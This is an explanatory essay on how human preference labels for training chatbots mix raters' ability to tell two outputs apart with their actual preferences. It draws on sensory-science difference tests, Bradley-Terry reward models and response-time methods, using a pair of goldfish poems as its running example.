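# Separating what raters can tell apart from what they prefer in human preference labels

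## What a preference label records

AI developers train and test chatbots partly on preference labels, which are records of which of two outputs a person chose as better. Sensory science, the study of how people perceive and like food, drink and other products, uses similar comparisons, but it has separate tests for whether people can tell two products apart and which one they like. A preference label depends on both the rater's ability to tell the outputs apart and their preference between them.

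In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, Nathan Lambert shows two answers to the request "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish," one from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both answers have eight lines. Answer A is written in rhyming couplets, while Answer B rhymes irregularly and its last line doesn't rhyme with any other.

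Suppose four raters compare the poems, and the developer is interested in the difference in rhyme. The first rater notices that A keeps rhyming, likes that, and clicks A. The second notices too but finds the couplets sing-song and clicks B. The third notices but has no preference, and clicks A because the form has no option for that. The fourth skims the poems, misses the difference in rhyme, and guesses B.

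The dataset now holds two votes for A and two for B. Each row contains the request, the chosen poem and the rejected poem, but not how the rater chose. Three of the four raters showed discrimination, the ability to detect a difference whatever one thinks of it. Only two had a hedonic preference, or simply a preference, meaning they liked one side of the difference more than the other.

### From a click to a reward model

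Preference labels matter because they are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for shaping a language model's behavior after its initial training on text. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the simplest version into four steps. First, people rank outputs. Second, where several people judged the same output, the developer combines their rankings. Third, the developer trains a reward model on the result so that it can score any output. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to adjust the language model. Direct preference optimization, an increasingly popular alternative, skips the reward model and uses the labels to adjust the language model directly.

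Much of the labeling is contract work. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, then the vendor delivers the data in weekly batches. The buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. A small contract costs about $500,000. Labels also come from ordinary users when a chatbot shows them two answers and asks them to choose. Some forms have five grades, with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight grades with no tie, so raters had to favor one answer. Developers commonly reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training the reward model.

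Few organizations publish both their labels and how they collected them. NVIDIA is the main exception. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people. Three to five raters judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues kept the three grades closest to each other and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. They averaged the three grades and rounded to the nearest whole number. They kept pairs that rounded to zero in the public dataset but did not train the reward models on them.

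If each of the goldfish raters had leaned only slightly, their grades under these rules would be −1, +1, −1 and +1. The three closest grades, whichever way they are chosen, would average a third of a point from zero. That rounds to zero, so the pair would drop out of training. If the first two raters had felt more strongly and given −2 and +2, the three closest grades would span three points and the pair would be removed from the dataset.

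A grade also doesn't simply measure how strongly a rater feels. Grades clustered near −2 and +2 in the parts of the collection handled by the vendor Scale AI, but near zero in the multilingual part, which another vendor handled. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments, though easier prompts in the multilingual part could also explain the difference.

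A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, the score r, for a given prompt and answer. To connect scores with choices, Lambert gives the standard formula, which goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The chance that a rater picks A depends only on A's score minus B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. The scores have no natural zero, so adding ten to all of them changes no prediction.

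Training fits the scores to the raters' clicks by lowering an average penalty. The penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If A leads by two points, the penalty is 0.13 for a click on A and 2.13 for a click on B. For the goldfish pair on its own, with two votes each way, the penalty is lowest when the poems have equal scores. Had the fourth rater guessed A, the count would be three to one, and the best-fitting lead for A would be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1 points. A real reward model fits many thousands of pairs at once, so one guess has little effect, but many evenly split guesses pull the scores of the two answers together.

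The formula takes only the choice as input, and the usual theory behind it readily attributes choices to preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, at times treats each rater as having a hidden reward function that determines which answer they prefer. This describes the first two goldfish raters well. The third rater's function, however, gives both poems the same reward, and the fourth rater may have a strong taste for couplets that didn't affect the choice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, object more broadly that the procedure assumes a preference behind every response, although people also answer without any real opinion.

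### Difference tests and liking tests

A food company that replaces one sweetener with a cheaper one needs to know whether customers will notice and whether those who notice will mind. Lawless (2013) writes in *Quantitative Sensory Analysis* that the "central dogma" of the field is that the test must fit the question. Analytic tests, which include difference tests, measure what people can perceive, while affective (or hedonic) tests measure what they like.

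Who is recruited depends on the test. For difference tests, a large food company typically uses 40 to 80 of its own employees, often after screening them for normal taste and smell. They need not buy the product but must be willing to eat it. For liking tests, the company recruits 100 or more regular users of that type of product and does not check how keen their senses are. If it wants to advertise the result, it commonly recruits 300 or more. Stone (2018), in *Example food*, recommends smaller panels of 20 to 30 people for difference tests, with each person repeating the test, and 75 to 100 for liking tests. Unlike Lawless, Stone wants difference assessors who use the product more than average.

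The case for screening assessors is that people vary widely in how well they can tell products apart. Stone estimates from more than fifty years of testing that about 30% of any population cannot do so better than chance, and finds that age, gender and frequency of use do not predict who they are. A company needs about 30 to 40 practice trials to learn whether a candidate qualifies. If it keeps the insensitive assessors, it runs a high risk of concluding that two different products are the same.

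Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, report wide agreement that trained assessors should not do tests of liking, because their training teaches them to leave out their own preferences and because a panel of about ten is too small to represent a market. There is less agreement on whether consumers can do analytical tests. Ares and Varela cite several studies in which training improved discrimination and several in which it made no difference, and they note that trained assessors outperform consumers mainly on products they have trained on. Companies sometimes run difference tests with consumers, and Lawless considers these panels less sensitive than panels of screened employees but better at predicting what the public will notice. *A methodological review in sensory analyses of chicken meat* accepts either experienced tasters or consumers for a difference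 test, but not a mixture, because experienced tasters give less noisy answers. The rule about who can do which test has loosened, but difference and liking are still treated as separate questions.

Three tests will come up repeatedly.

In a triangle test, the assessor receives three samples labeled with code numbers, two of them the same, and must pick the odd one out. An assessor who notices no difference will still be right about one time in three by guessing.

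In an ABX test, the assessor examines samples A and B, then says which one a third sample, X, matches. An assessor who guesses will be right half the time.

In a paired preference test, a consumer tries two products and says which they like better. No choice is wrong, so the tester cannot count correct answers and compare the count with chance.

Triangle and ABX tests have correct answers, so a tester can catch people who cannot tell the samples apart. But they don't measure how much people value the samples. The latest edition of the international standard for triangle tests, ISO's *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Triangle test* (2021), is no longer restricted to food and drink, so the method can in principle be used on other kinds of samples. But as ISO defines it, a triangle test determines neither the size nor the direction of a difference, nor which attribute causes it, so picking out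 the odd soup every time doesn't show whether an assessor likes it.

Chatbot raters fill in a paired preference test, normally with no difference test beside it. ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Two-Sample Acceptance and Preference Testing With Consumers* (2021) warns that consumers in such a test may prefer one product to another and still find the preferred one unacceptable. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen chatbot answer is often only the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

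### Two causes of disagreement, two remedies

Suppose ten programmers compare two pieces of code and split five to five because half of them missed a bug in one. The developer can fix that by hiring more experienced raters, giving them more time, or letting them run the code. NVIDIA took steps of this kind when it required software engineering experience for the coding comparisons and encouraged raters to check claims with an internet search. These steps would not help if ten readers split five to five over the goldfish poems because all of them heard the rhymes and five disliked them. The developer would then have to decide whether to follow the majority, adapt to each user, or favor the audience it built the product for.

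Raters' tastes commonly differ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) drew 100 random cases of disagreement from each of two datasets and sorted them by cause. The causes included length, format, personal taste, and whether and how the chatbot refused a request. This is good evidence that the answers differed in ways people could reasonably disagree about, but weaker evidence that the original raters disagreed for those reasons, since a researcher who studies a pair closely may see a difference that one of the raters never noticed.

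*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes sorting disagreement between raters by task. It treats disagreement as noise for the developer to correct when it comes from human error or a poor method, and as signal to record when raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience. This helps in planning a study, but a single task can produce both kinds of disagreement. Judging poems is highly subjective, yet one of the four votes on the goldfish pair came from a person who missed the difference.

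The distinction also affects whom a developer should recruit and how it should check their work. Coyne distinguishes between raters who supply evidence and raters who, as representatives of the public, have a kind of authority over how the system should behave. Raters who supply evidence about a fact should have the relevant expertise, and agreement among them is a reasonable check on quality. Raters who speak for the public should be a random or representative sample, and the developer should not expect them to agree. A single label can call on both roles, but a person who represents users very well may be bad at finding bugs. Coyne advises breaking annotation into separate dimensions and designing the collection for each.

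A developer that mistakes differences in taste for rater error will coach its raters until they agree, and its data will no longer reflect the users who liked the other answer. If it instead treats errors as differences in taste, it may conclude that some users are happy with broken code. Wang and colleagues say they removed pairs with large disagreements because these suggested either that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had "missed important aspects" of it. The filter therefore removed evidence that NVIDIA's users want different things, along with evidence that its raters needed help.

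## Why choices alone cannot separate the two

Suppose 1,000 raters compare the goldfish poems and 600 choose A, the one in couplets. Readers may mildly favor couplets, but the count would be the same if only 200 raters noticed the difference in rhyme, all 200 loved the couplets, and the other 800 guessed.

Let q be the detection rate, the chance that a rater detects the difference in a pair. Let θ be the taste share, the share who prefer A among the raters who detect the difference. Raters who miss it guess, and half of their guesses go to A. The share choosing A is then

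P(A) = qθ + (1 − q)/2

Here are three combinations that give 60%, with the clicks counted per 1,000 raters:

| q | θ | Clicks on A from raters who detect | Clicks on A from guessers | Total for A | Total for A if everyone detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 350 | 250 | 600 | 700 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 600 | 0 | 600 | 600 |

Asking raters to read the poems aloud might turn a slight majority into a unanimous choice if q is 0.2, but it would change nothing if q is 1.

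Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives P(A) − ½ = q(θ − ½). If raters choose A 60% of the time, the product is 0.1, and every q from 0.2 to 1 has a θ that fits. A million more labels would give a more precise estimate of the product but would not separate q from θ. The developer still learns that at least 20% of raters detected the difference and that most of those preferred A. An even split reveals less, because it fits every value of q.

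Sensory scientists use the same mixture to score difference tests. Christensen (2023), in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, writes the chance of a correct answer as p_c = p_g + p_d(1 − p_g), where p_g is the chance of guessing right and p_d is the chance of discriminating. If 60% of assessors answer a triangle test correctly, p_g is one third and p_d is 0.4. We can solve for p_d because everyone who detects the odd sample gives the same, correct answer, which leaves p_d as the only unknown. In a preference test, people who detect the difference can prefer either sample, so θ is a second unknown.

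Christensen warns that it is almost always unreasonable to sort people into those who always discriminate and those who always guess. It is safer to read q as a chance that applies to each comparison. Guesses may also split unevenly, for example if raters who guess favor the answer shown first. That bias is a third unknown, although showing each answer first equally often cancels it on average.

### Can a preference exist without discrimination?

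The formula attributes no taste to raters who miss the difference. Whether that is right depends on what "preference" means. The psychologist F. W. Irwin treated discrimination and preference together in *An Analysis of the Concepts of Discrimination and Preference* (1958). A preference in the sense of a standing taste can exist without discrimination, since a rater who loves couplets may skim the poems and not notice which one uses them. But preference labels are supposed to record a liking that produced the particular choice, and this does require discrimination, because a difference that did not register with the rater could not have guided the choice.

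However, a rater can detect a difference without being able to describe it. Suppose a rater sees the two poems 20 times, in shuffled positions and mixed in with other work, and picks A 18 times but cannot say why. Someone guessing would pick A that often in about one of every 5,000 sets of 20, so the rater is responding to something in the poems. Consistent choices are evidence that a rater can tell the poems apart, but an even split is not evidence that they can't, since a rater who hears the rhymes and doesn't care about them would also pick A about half the time.

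### Precision and the size of the gap

The problem doesn't depend on dividing comparisons into detections and guesses. Economists often use random-utility models, in which a person compares two options by how much each is worth to them, plus some noise. The version closest to reward modeling is the Bradley–Terry formula with one added term, β:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A − r_B is the utility gap and β is the rater's precision, which falls as noise rises. If 60% of choices favor A, β times the gap is about 0.41. A precision of 1 with a gap of 0.41 would produce that share, and so would a precision of 0.2 with a gap of about 2. The standard reward-model formula sets β to 1 for everyone, so noisy raters make the answers look closer in quality than they are.

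*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that when scores follow a bell curve, the expected share of correct labels depends on the product of the raters' precision and the spread of the scores. The share rises from about 73% to 84% when the square of that product goes from 2 to 10. Either more careful raters or more varied answers could cause that rise, and the paper describes the two effects as "always coupled."

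Researchers disagree about what β means. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* treats it as the annotator's ability, while *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats a parameter in the same position as the annotator's level of commitment. The labels are consistent with either interpretation, but a developer would address low ability with training and low commitment with better pay or closer checks.

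The two formulas make different predictions across many pairs. In the mixture, a detection rate of 0.2 means A's share can never exceed 60%, even if every rater who detects the difference prefers A. In the precision model, a large enough gap can bring A's share arbitrarily close to 100%, even when precision is low. The mixture suits a rater who sometimes doesn't read the second poem, and the precision model suits one who reads both but only faintly notices the rhymes. To find out which applies, the developer would need pairs whose gaps it already knew.

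### Borrowing a scale from other raters

Choices can reveal relative precision if many raters share one utility scale. Suppose two raters judge many pairs with the same unknown gap, and one picks A 82% of the time while the other picks it 62% of the time. Precision times gap is then about 1.5 for the first rater and 0.5 for the second. If the gap is the same for both raters, the first is about three times as precise, whatever the size of the gap.

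In *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (2013), Chen, Bennett and colleagues built a widely copied method, Crowd-BT, on this assumption. Each item has one score s, the same for all annotators, and each annotator has a quality η, the chance of agreeing with the true order of a pair. If the Bradley–Terry formula gives A probability p, the annotator picks A with probability ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p). This is the q–θ mixture in different notation, with q = 2η − 1 and p in place of θ. An annotator with η = 0.8 detects the true order 60% of the time and guesses otherwise. The algorithm alternates between fitting the scores with the qualities fixed and fitting the qualities with the scores fixed.

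Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, do the same with the precision formula. Doubling every score and halving every rater's precision leaves all the predictions unchanged, so they fix the overall spread of the scores by convention. Their method therefore shows which raters are more precise than others, but not how precise any rater is in absolute terms.

A shared scale is reasonable when the items have a true order. Chen and colleagues give the example of grading texts by reading difficulty, where an annotator who ranks a physics paper as easier than a picture book has made a mistake. If the same method is applied to poems and the crowd mostly likes couplets, it can misjudge readers who hear every rhyme but have different tastes. A reader who always prefers irregular rhyme gets an η near 0, the value for "malicious or poorly informed" annotators, and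 the algorithm counts each of that reader's votes for B as a vote for A. Shejole and colleagues call the equivalent rater adversarial. A reader who agrees with the crowd on only half the pairs gets an η near 0.5, like someone clicking at random, and the algorithm ignores those votes.

The shared scale makes precision measurable by assuming that raters do not differ in taste. The developer cannot make that assumption if it wants to measure both precision and differences in taste.

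Choice modelers, who study decisions such as how people travel to work, have argued over the same problem for decades. They call precision "scale." Surveys of two groups can give different estimates of what people value merely because one group answered more noisily. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (1993), Swait and Louviere test for this by multiplying all of one group's estimates by a single number and checking whether the two sets then match.

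This also applies to rater labels if the developer knows several features of each answer. Suppose one vendor's raters give weights of 4 to accuracy, 2 to brevity and 1 to warmth, and another vendor's give 2, 1 and 0.5. A difference in precision alone could explain that. If the second group's weight on warmth were −0.5 instead, the groups would have to differ in what they value. The test can reject the idea that only precision differs, but it can't prove it, because the second group might care half as much about everything.

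Hess and Train argued in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (2017) that none of the standard models separates variation in scale between people from other reasons why a person's weights might all be large or small together. If a model allows only for variation in scale, its estimate of scale also includes the effects of those other reasons. The problem is harder with rater data than with most travel surveys, because a developer rarely has a complete list of the features that raters responded to and may have only a few labels from each person.

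### Behavior, preferences and irrationality

Crowd-BT's predicted choices also stay the same if one reverses the sign of every score and replaces every η with 1 − η. One therefore cannot tell from the labels alone whether the annotators are good or always pick the worse item. Chen and colleagues resolve this by starting the algorithm from the assumption that annotators are good, or from a few expert-labeled pairs.

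Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty is general. They model a person as a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behavior, including all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior. Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner.

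For a rater who always picks the rhyming poem, at least these accounts fit:

- The rater values rhyme and chooses what they value.
- The rater hates rhyme and always chooses what they value least.
- The rater values nothing and follows a fixed rule of clicking on rhyme.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual scientific remedy for this kind of problem, doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and the accounts above contain little else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account of human biases is longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity cannot even separate a person's likes from their dislikes. The argument depends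 on measuring length in a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions," which no amount of observed behavior can supply.

The theorem covers more than the problem with preference labels. The q–θ formula already assumes that raters who detect a difference choose the side they like, which rules out the perverse rater, and few developers would object to that assumption. This leaves the narrower question of how much of a 60% share comes from detection and how much from taste, which the theorem doesn't show to be unanswerable.

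A difference test, such as a triangle test, can separate what people can tell apart from what they prefer. The tester sets the assessor's goal, so success or failure reflects ability. The tester still has to assume that the assessor is trying, because a bored assessor who guesses gets the same results as one who cannot perceive the difference. To apply the result to preference labels, the developer must also assume that people notice as much when judging which poem is better as when looking for a difference.

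### Data that can break the tie

The most direct remedy is to run a discrimination test on the same pair. If q turns out to be 0.5, the 60% share gives θ = ½ + 0.1/0.5 = 0.7. Pairs with a known difference also help. Suppose one of two programs plainly fails to run, so that everyone who notices prefers the other. Then θ is 1, and if 80% of raters pick the working program, q is 0.6. But that estimate applies to broken programs and is little evidence of whether the same raters hear rhymes. Placebo pairs (two identical items shown as if they differed) and repeated presentations of the same pair add information about how people answer when they have no preference.

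These methods all require extra judgments. Response times don't, because a labeling website can record how long each judgment takes.

### What response times add

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better to them. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decisions in psychology, explains this as a race between two limits. Evidence builds up from zero, drifting toward A or B at a rate equal to the utility gap r, with random noise on top. The person chooses A when the total reaches +a and B when it reaches −a. The threshold a represents caution. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the resulting formulas:

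P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar))

mean time = a · tanh(ar) / r

where tanh is a standard S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If r is zero, the mean time is a².

Suppose two raters each pick A 60% of the time over many repetitions. One has a threshold of 1 and a gap of 0.20, and the other has a threshold of 2 and a gap of 0.10. Their choices are indistinguishable, but they take about 1 and 4 units of time on average. The times show that the slower rater is more cautious and has the smaller gap.

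Adding response times separates caution from the utility gap, but it does not fully separate discrimination from preference, because the formulas fix the noise level. If the drift, the threshold and the noise all doubled, neither the choices nor the times would change, so the data reveal only the ratio of the gap to the noise. A rater who barely hears the rhymes but loves them can therefore look the same as one who hears them clearly and likes them slightly.

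In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) use response times with far weaker assumptions. They first point out that a clear majority of choices for A need not mean that a person values A more on average. Suppose someone's feelings about the poems fluctuate, so that they like A better by one unit on 60% of occasions and B better by three units on the other 40%. They usually pick A, but they value B 0.6 units more on average.

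The times can expose this. If stronger feelings produce faster choices, that person's clicks on B will be quick. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A has the higher average utility, or at least ties, if

F_B(t) ≤ [p / (1 − p)] · F_A(t) for every time t

Here p is the share of choices for A, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the fractions of A choices and B choices made within time t. Suppose all the decisions start at once and we count the choices as they come in. If the count for B never exceeds the count for A, then A is preferred. In the example, the 40 quick choices for B come in before the 60 slower ones for A, so the test doesn't establish a preference for A.

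The proof does not assume a particular shape for the noise, and data from standard drift-diffusion models always pass the test in the right direction. If the noise is symmetric, we can also use response times to compare the strength of preference between pairs. The right measure is the (1 − p)/p quantile of response times for the more popular option, where p is the share of choices it wins, and not the average. For an option that wins 80% of the time, this is the 25th percentile.

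But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues deliberately leave open whether the noise comes from imperfect perception, changing moods or differences between people. That makes the result robust, but it also means that a developer can learn from a passed test which poem has the higher average utility and not how many raters noticed the rhyme.

Machine-learning researchers have begun adding response times to reward models. Sawarni and colleagues designed a training loss that combines choices with response times, and it outperformed training on choices alone in experiments that included preferences over images. The benefit is greatest when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 1, doubling a gap from 2.3 to 4.6 raises A's share only from 99% to 99.99%, but it halves the mean response time. Their method assumes that all raters share one reward function, so it measures a shared taste more accurately but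 doesn't detect differences in taste between raters.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, drop that assumption. They let every rater have a different utility gap and estimate the average gap, even if each anonymous rater contributes only one label. Choices alone can get the average wrong because a click doesn't record how strong a preference is. Suppose A has couplets, and 60 of 100 readers prefer it by one unit of utility while 40 prefer B by two. With a threshold of 1, about 54% of clicks go to A, although average utility favors B. The readers who prefer B tend to answer faster, and the method gives quick answers more weight.

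In simulations, the error of their estimate kept shrinking as data accumulated, while the error of the choice-only estimate leveled off. They also tested the method on 13,793 real decisions by 98 people choosing between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. On a measure of similarity to the participants' average preferences, where 1 is a perfect match, the method reached about 0.998, against 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The gain is small, and the choices involved two amounts and a delay, which take much less reading than two chatbot answers. The method also estimates an average gap, which is a different quantity from θ, since a few people with strong preferences can produce the same average as many with mild ones.

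Reading time is a further difficulty with preference labels for text. If reading adds the same delay to every judgment, Echenique and colleagues can estimate the delay and subtract it. They leave cases where the delay varies between people or judgments to future work. Sawarni and colleagues note that the delay may depend on the text. A rater who takes two minutes to judge a pair of long answers may have been reading for nearly all of that time and deciding for only a few seconds.

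The other difficulty is that raters differ in caution. The method of Echenique and colleagues assumes a common threshold, and they prove that if thresholds vary, their estimate converges to the lowest one in the group. This problem is likely in labeling work, since some raters study each pair and others rush. Under a common threshold, a rater who skimmed both responses and chose quickly would appear to have a strong preference. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate threshold for each type of task or pool of raters, which would help if people within a pool are similarly careful. Developers would first have to record response times, which the standard preference datasets for language models don't include.

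## Choosing what counts as a difference when there is no physical reference

A difference test needs a correct answer that the tester knows in advance. A researcher testing whether people can taste a change in sweetness can put 40 grams of sugar in one batch of lemonade and 44 in another. In a triangle test, two cups come from one batch and one from the other, and the correct answer is the single cup. If nobody can pick it out, the researcher can increase the difference to 8 grams. An audio engineer testing a compression format keeps the uncompressed recording, and so knows which file is the original and how heavily the other one was compressed.

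Claude's and GPT-4o's poems about an optimistic goldfish aren't degraded copies of an original, and no unit like the gram measures how much they differ. A developer who wants to run a difference test on them has to decide what counts as a right answer, and that decision determines which ability the test measures.

### What a reference does in a listening test

*Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) describes MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor", a widely used listening test from ITU, the United Nations agency that sets broadcasting standards. The listener can switch freely between the original recording, labeled as such, and a set of unlabeled versions, and rates each unlabeled version from 0 to 100. Most of these versions come from the systems under test. One is the original again, which is the hidden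 reference. Two more are anchors, copies that the tester has deliberately damaged by filtering out the sound above 3.5 kHz in one and above 7 kHz in the other. A test of eight systems therefore has eleven unlabeled versions.

The ratings of the eight systems are opinions, but the tester can check the other three ratings. The ITU excludes a listener who rates the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items, or the 7 kHz anchor above 90 on more than 15%. If more than a quarter of listeners rate that anchor above 90 on an item, the filter may have removed little that anyone could hear, so nobody is excluded because of that item. Good listeners can also mark down the hidden reference. AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation* explains that when a system sounds very similar to the original, listeners may give the 100 to the system instead.

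According to ITU, listeners have trouble hearing slight damage to a recording, but when the damage is obvious, they have trouble deciding which kind is more annoying. ITU describes that decision as weighing a preference. Including the original recording as a hidden reference shows whether a listener can hear slight damage, which helps the tester tell whether the listener is having trouble with discrimination or preference.

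A reference can also distort the ratings. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024) examined tests of synthetic speech, where the reference is one recording of a sentence that people could read aloud well in many ways. Raters tended to give higher scores to systems that matched the reference. An anchor that closely resembled the reference also biased them against the other systems. If a developer wrote a poem for the goldfish request and used it as the reference, raters might likewise favor poems that resembled it.

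ITU's *Method for the subjective quality assessment of audible differences of sound systems* (2019) is a separate procedure for cases with no suitable original, such as comparing different ways of rendering spatial sound over headphones. Listeners compare each version with an "internal reference", which is what they expect good sound to be like. They can then rate named attributes, such as how accurately they can locate a sound. The tester repeats at least two samples to check how consistently each listener rates them, and if possible includes a system whose quality is already well understood.

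Chatbot raters are in a similar position to these listeners. Repetition can reveal a careless rater, but the tester still can't mark a rating as wrong, because people expect different things. Spanio, Poltronieri and Rocamora (2026) report in *PANEL* that researchers often adapt MUSHRA-style software to evaluate generative models. Their platform can show two outputs for the same prompt side by side and report how often each wins, but neither output is an original.

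### Identical texts make the test too easy

The simplest way to create a right answer is to copy one of the texts. But if a rater sees Claude's poem twice and GPT-4o's once, in random order, they can pick the odd one out by comparing the first few words of each. Someone who reads no English could do it by matching letters. A score of 100% would show only that the two poems contain different words, which the developer already knew, and not that anyone had noticed the rhyme. An ABX test has the same problem if X is an exact copy of A or B.

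Two cups of soup from one pot are also the same, but a taster can compare them only by tasting, whereas a rater can match two strings of text without taking in what they say or how they sound. Audio testers face a milder version of this problem. The ITU requires a 5-millisecond fade whenever the listener switches between versions, partly so that listeners don't identify a version by the change in tone at an abrupt switch. A developer could show the poems one at a time instead of side by side, but the task would then partly test memory.

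Identical texts do work as a check on attention. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how alike pairs of chatbot answers were, from 1 to 5, and to ignore which was better. The raters judged overall similarity in one round and, a day later, judged meaning and form separately. Each person saw 33 or 34 ordinary pairs and two catch items that paired an answer with itself. Of the 48 judgments of catch items, 46 were 5s and the other two were 4s, given for meaning and form on a single item.

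Each rater also saw three of the ordinary pairs again, with the two sides swapped and at least 12 items in between. Raters repeated their exact rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and never changed a rating by more than one point. They agreed less with each other, especially about meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for form but 0.33 for meaning. The small number of repeats makes this modest evidence, but it suggests that people can have a steady idea of what counts as "the same meaning" without sharing it. A developer therefore can't assume that raters will provide a common unit of difference where no physical one exists.

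The catch items show that the raters were looking at the texts, but not how small a difference they would have noticed. A person can easily recognize two identical summaries and still miss a wrong date when the summaries differ.

### When "same" has to mean "same source"

If a developer avoids copies by asking the model for a second answer, the two answers will differ. Qiu and colleagues measured by how much, using 18 models, 279 prompts and at least 30 answers from each model to each prompt. These are some of the average distances between two answers to the same prompt:

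| Measure | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Length, in characters | 486 | 1,511 |
| Overlap in wording (ROUGE-L), as a distance from 0 to 1 | 0.736 | 0.822 |
| Match between sentences in content, as a distance | 0.263 | 0.321 |
| Use of headers, as a distance | 0.080 | 0.404 |

Two answers from the same model overlap in wording only slightly more than answers from two different models. For newly generated answers, "same" can therefore only mean "from the same source", and the developer has to ask whether answers differ more between sources than within each one.

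Food scientists have this problem with products that vary from batch to batch. Suppose a company changes the recipe for a vegetable stew and runs a triangle test with one batch of each recipe. The panel may tell the two stews apart merely because any two batches differ. ESN's *Guidelines for Consumer Testing*, advice from a network of sensory research institutes, warns that triangle tests on such products often give false positives.

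The degree-of-difference test was designed for these products. Panelists rate how different two samples are, from "not at all different" to "extremely different", and the tester compares ratings across pairs. In *Degree of difference testing*, Pecore, Stoer and colleagues (2006) describe the original 1985 design, which compares one batch of the usual product with itself, with a second usual batch and with the test product. They point out that this design can miss a test product that falls outside the normal range.

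The choice of reference can change whether a new model looks different, as the length of chatbot answers shows. Suppose the old model gives one answer of 300 words and another of 400, and the new model's answer has 200. If the 300-word answer is the reference, the old model's other answer and the new model's answer are each 100 words away, so the new model looks normal. If the 400-word answer is the reference, the new model's answer is 200 words away. Pecore and colleagues therefore compare the test product with each of the usual batches and drop the comparison of a batch with itself. In an example from ESN, a manufacturer uses this method with 30 panelists, who each rate three pairs. ESN also describes an extension with two test batches and six pairs.

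The six-pair version suits language models well, because both models' answers vary. Suppose raters score how different two answers are on a scale from 0 to 10. They give an average of 3.0 to the pair from the old model, 3.4 to the pair from the new model, and 5.0 to the four pairs that mix the models. The average within a model is 3.2, so changing the model adds 1.8 points. If the mixed pairs had also averaged 3.2, the raters would have seen no more difference between the models than within them.

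Comparing the 5.0 with zero would be a mistake. *Thurstonian Model for the Difference-from-Control Test* (2025) explains why for a similar test, in which assessors rate how far each sample is from a known control, and some of the samples are secretly the control. Perception is noisy, so two tastings of the same thing rarely seem exactly alike. The ratings record the size of the apparent difference but not its direction, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Under the model, the average perceived difference between identical samples is 1.13 times the noise in a single tasting. By the same formula, a real difference equal to that noise raises the average only to about 1.40 times the noise.

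For text, the hidden control should be a second answer from the model that wrote the control, rather than a copy of the control. Raters would recognize a copy, as they did in the homogeneity study, and rate the difference at or near zero. Any new answer would then look different by comparison, even one from the same model.

Samples can be repeated without a separate panel. Compusense's *Similarity-to-Ideal and Degree-of-Difference* (2015) describes a consumer test in which each person receives two samples of each of two products. On the first bite, they rate how close each sample is to their ideal, which implies a preference. On the second, they rate how different each sample is from the first one served. One of the later samples is the same product as the first, which provides a baseline. A rater could do the same with four chatbot answers by reading each one twice.

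Developers can also use same-source samples to build a test with right and wrong answers. For each prompt, the rater sees two responses from one model and one from another, and identifies the one from the other model. Alternatively, the rater first studies several responses from one model and then says whether each new response came from it. This second test resembles the "A – not A" test, which BSI, the British standards body, recommends particularly where strictly identical samples are hard to obtain.

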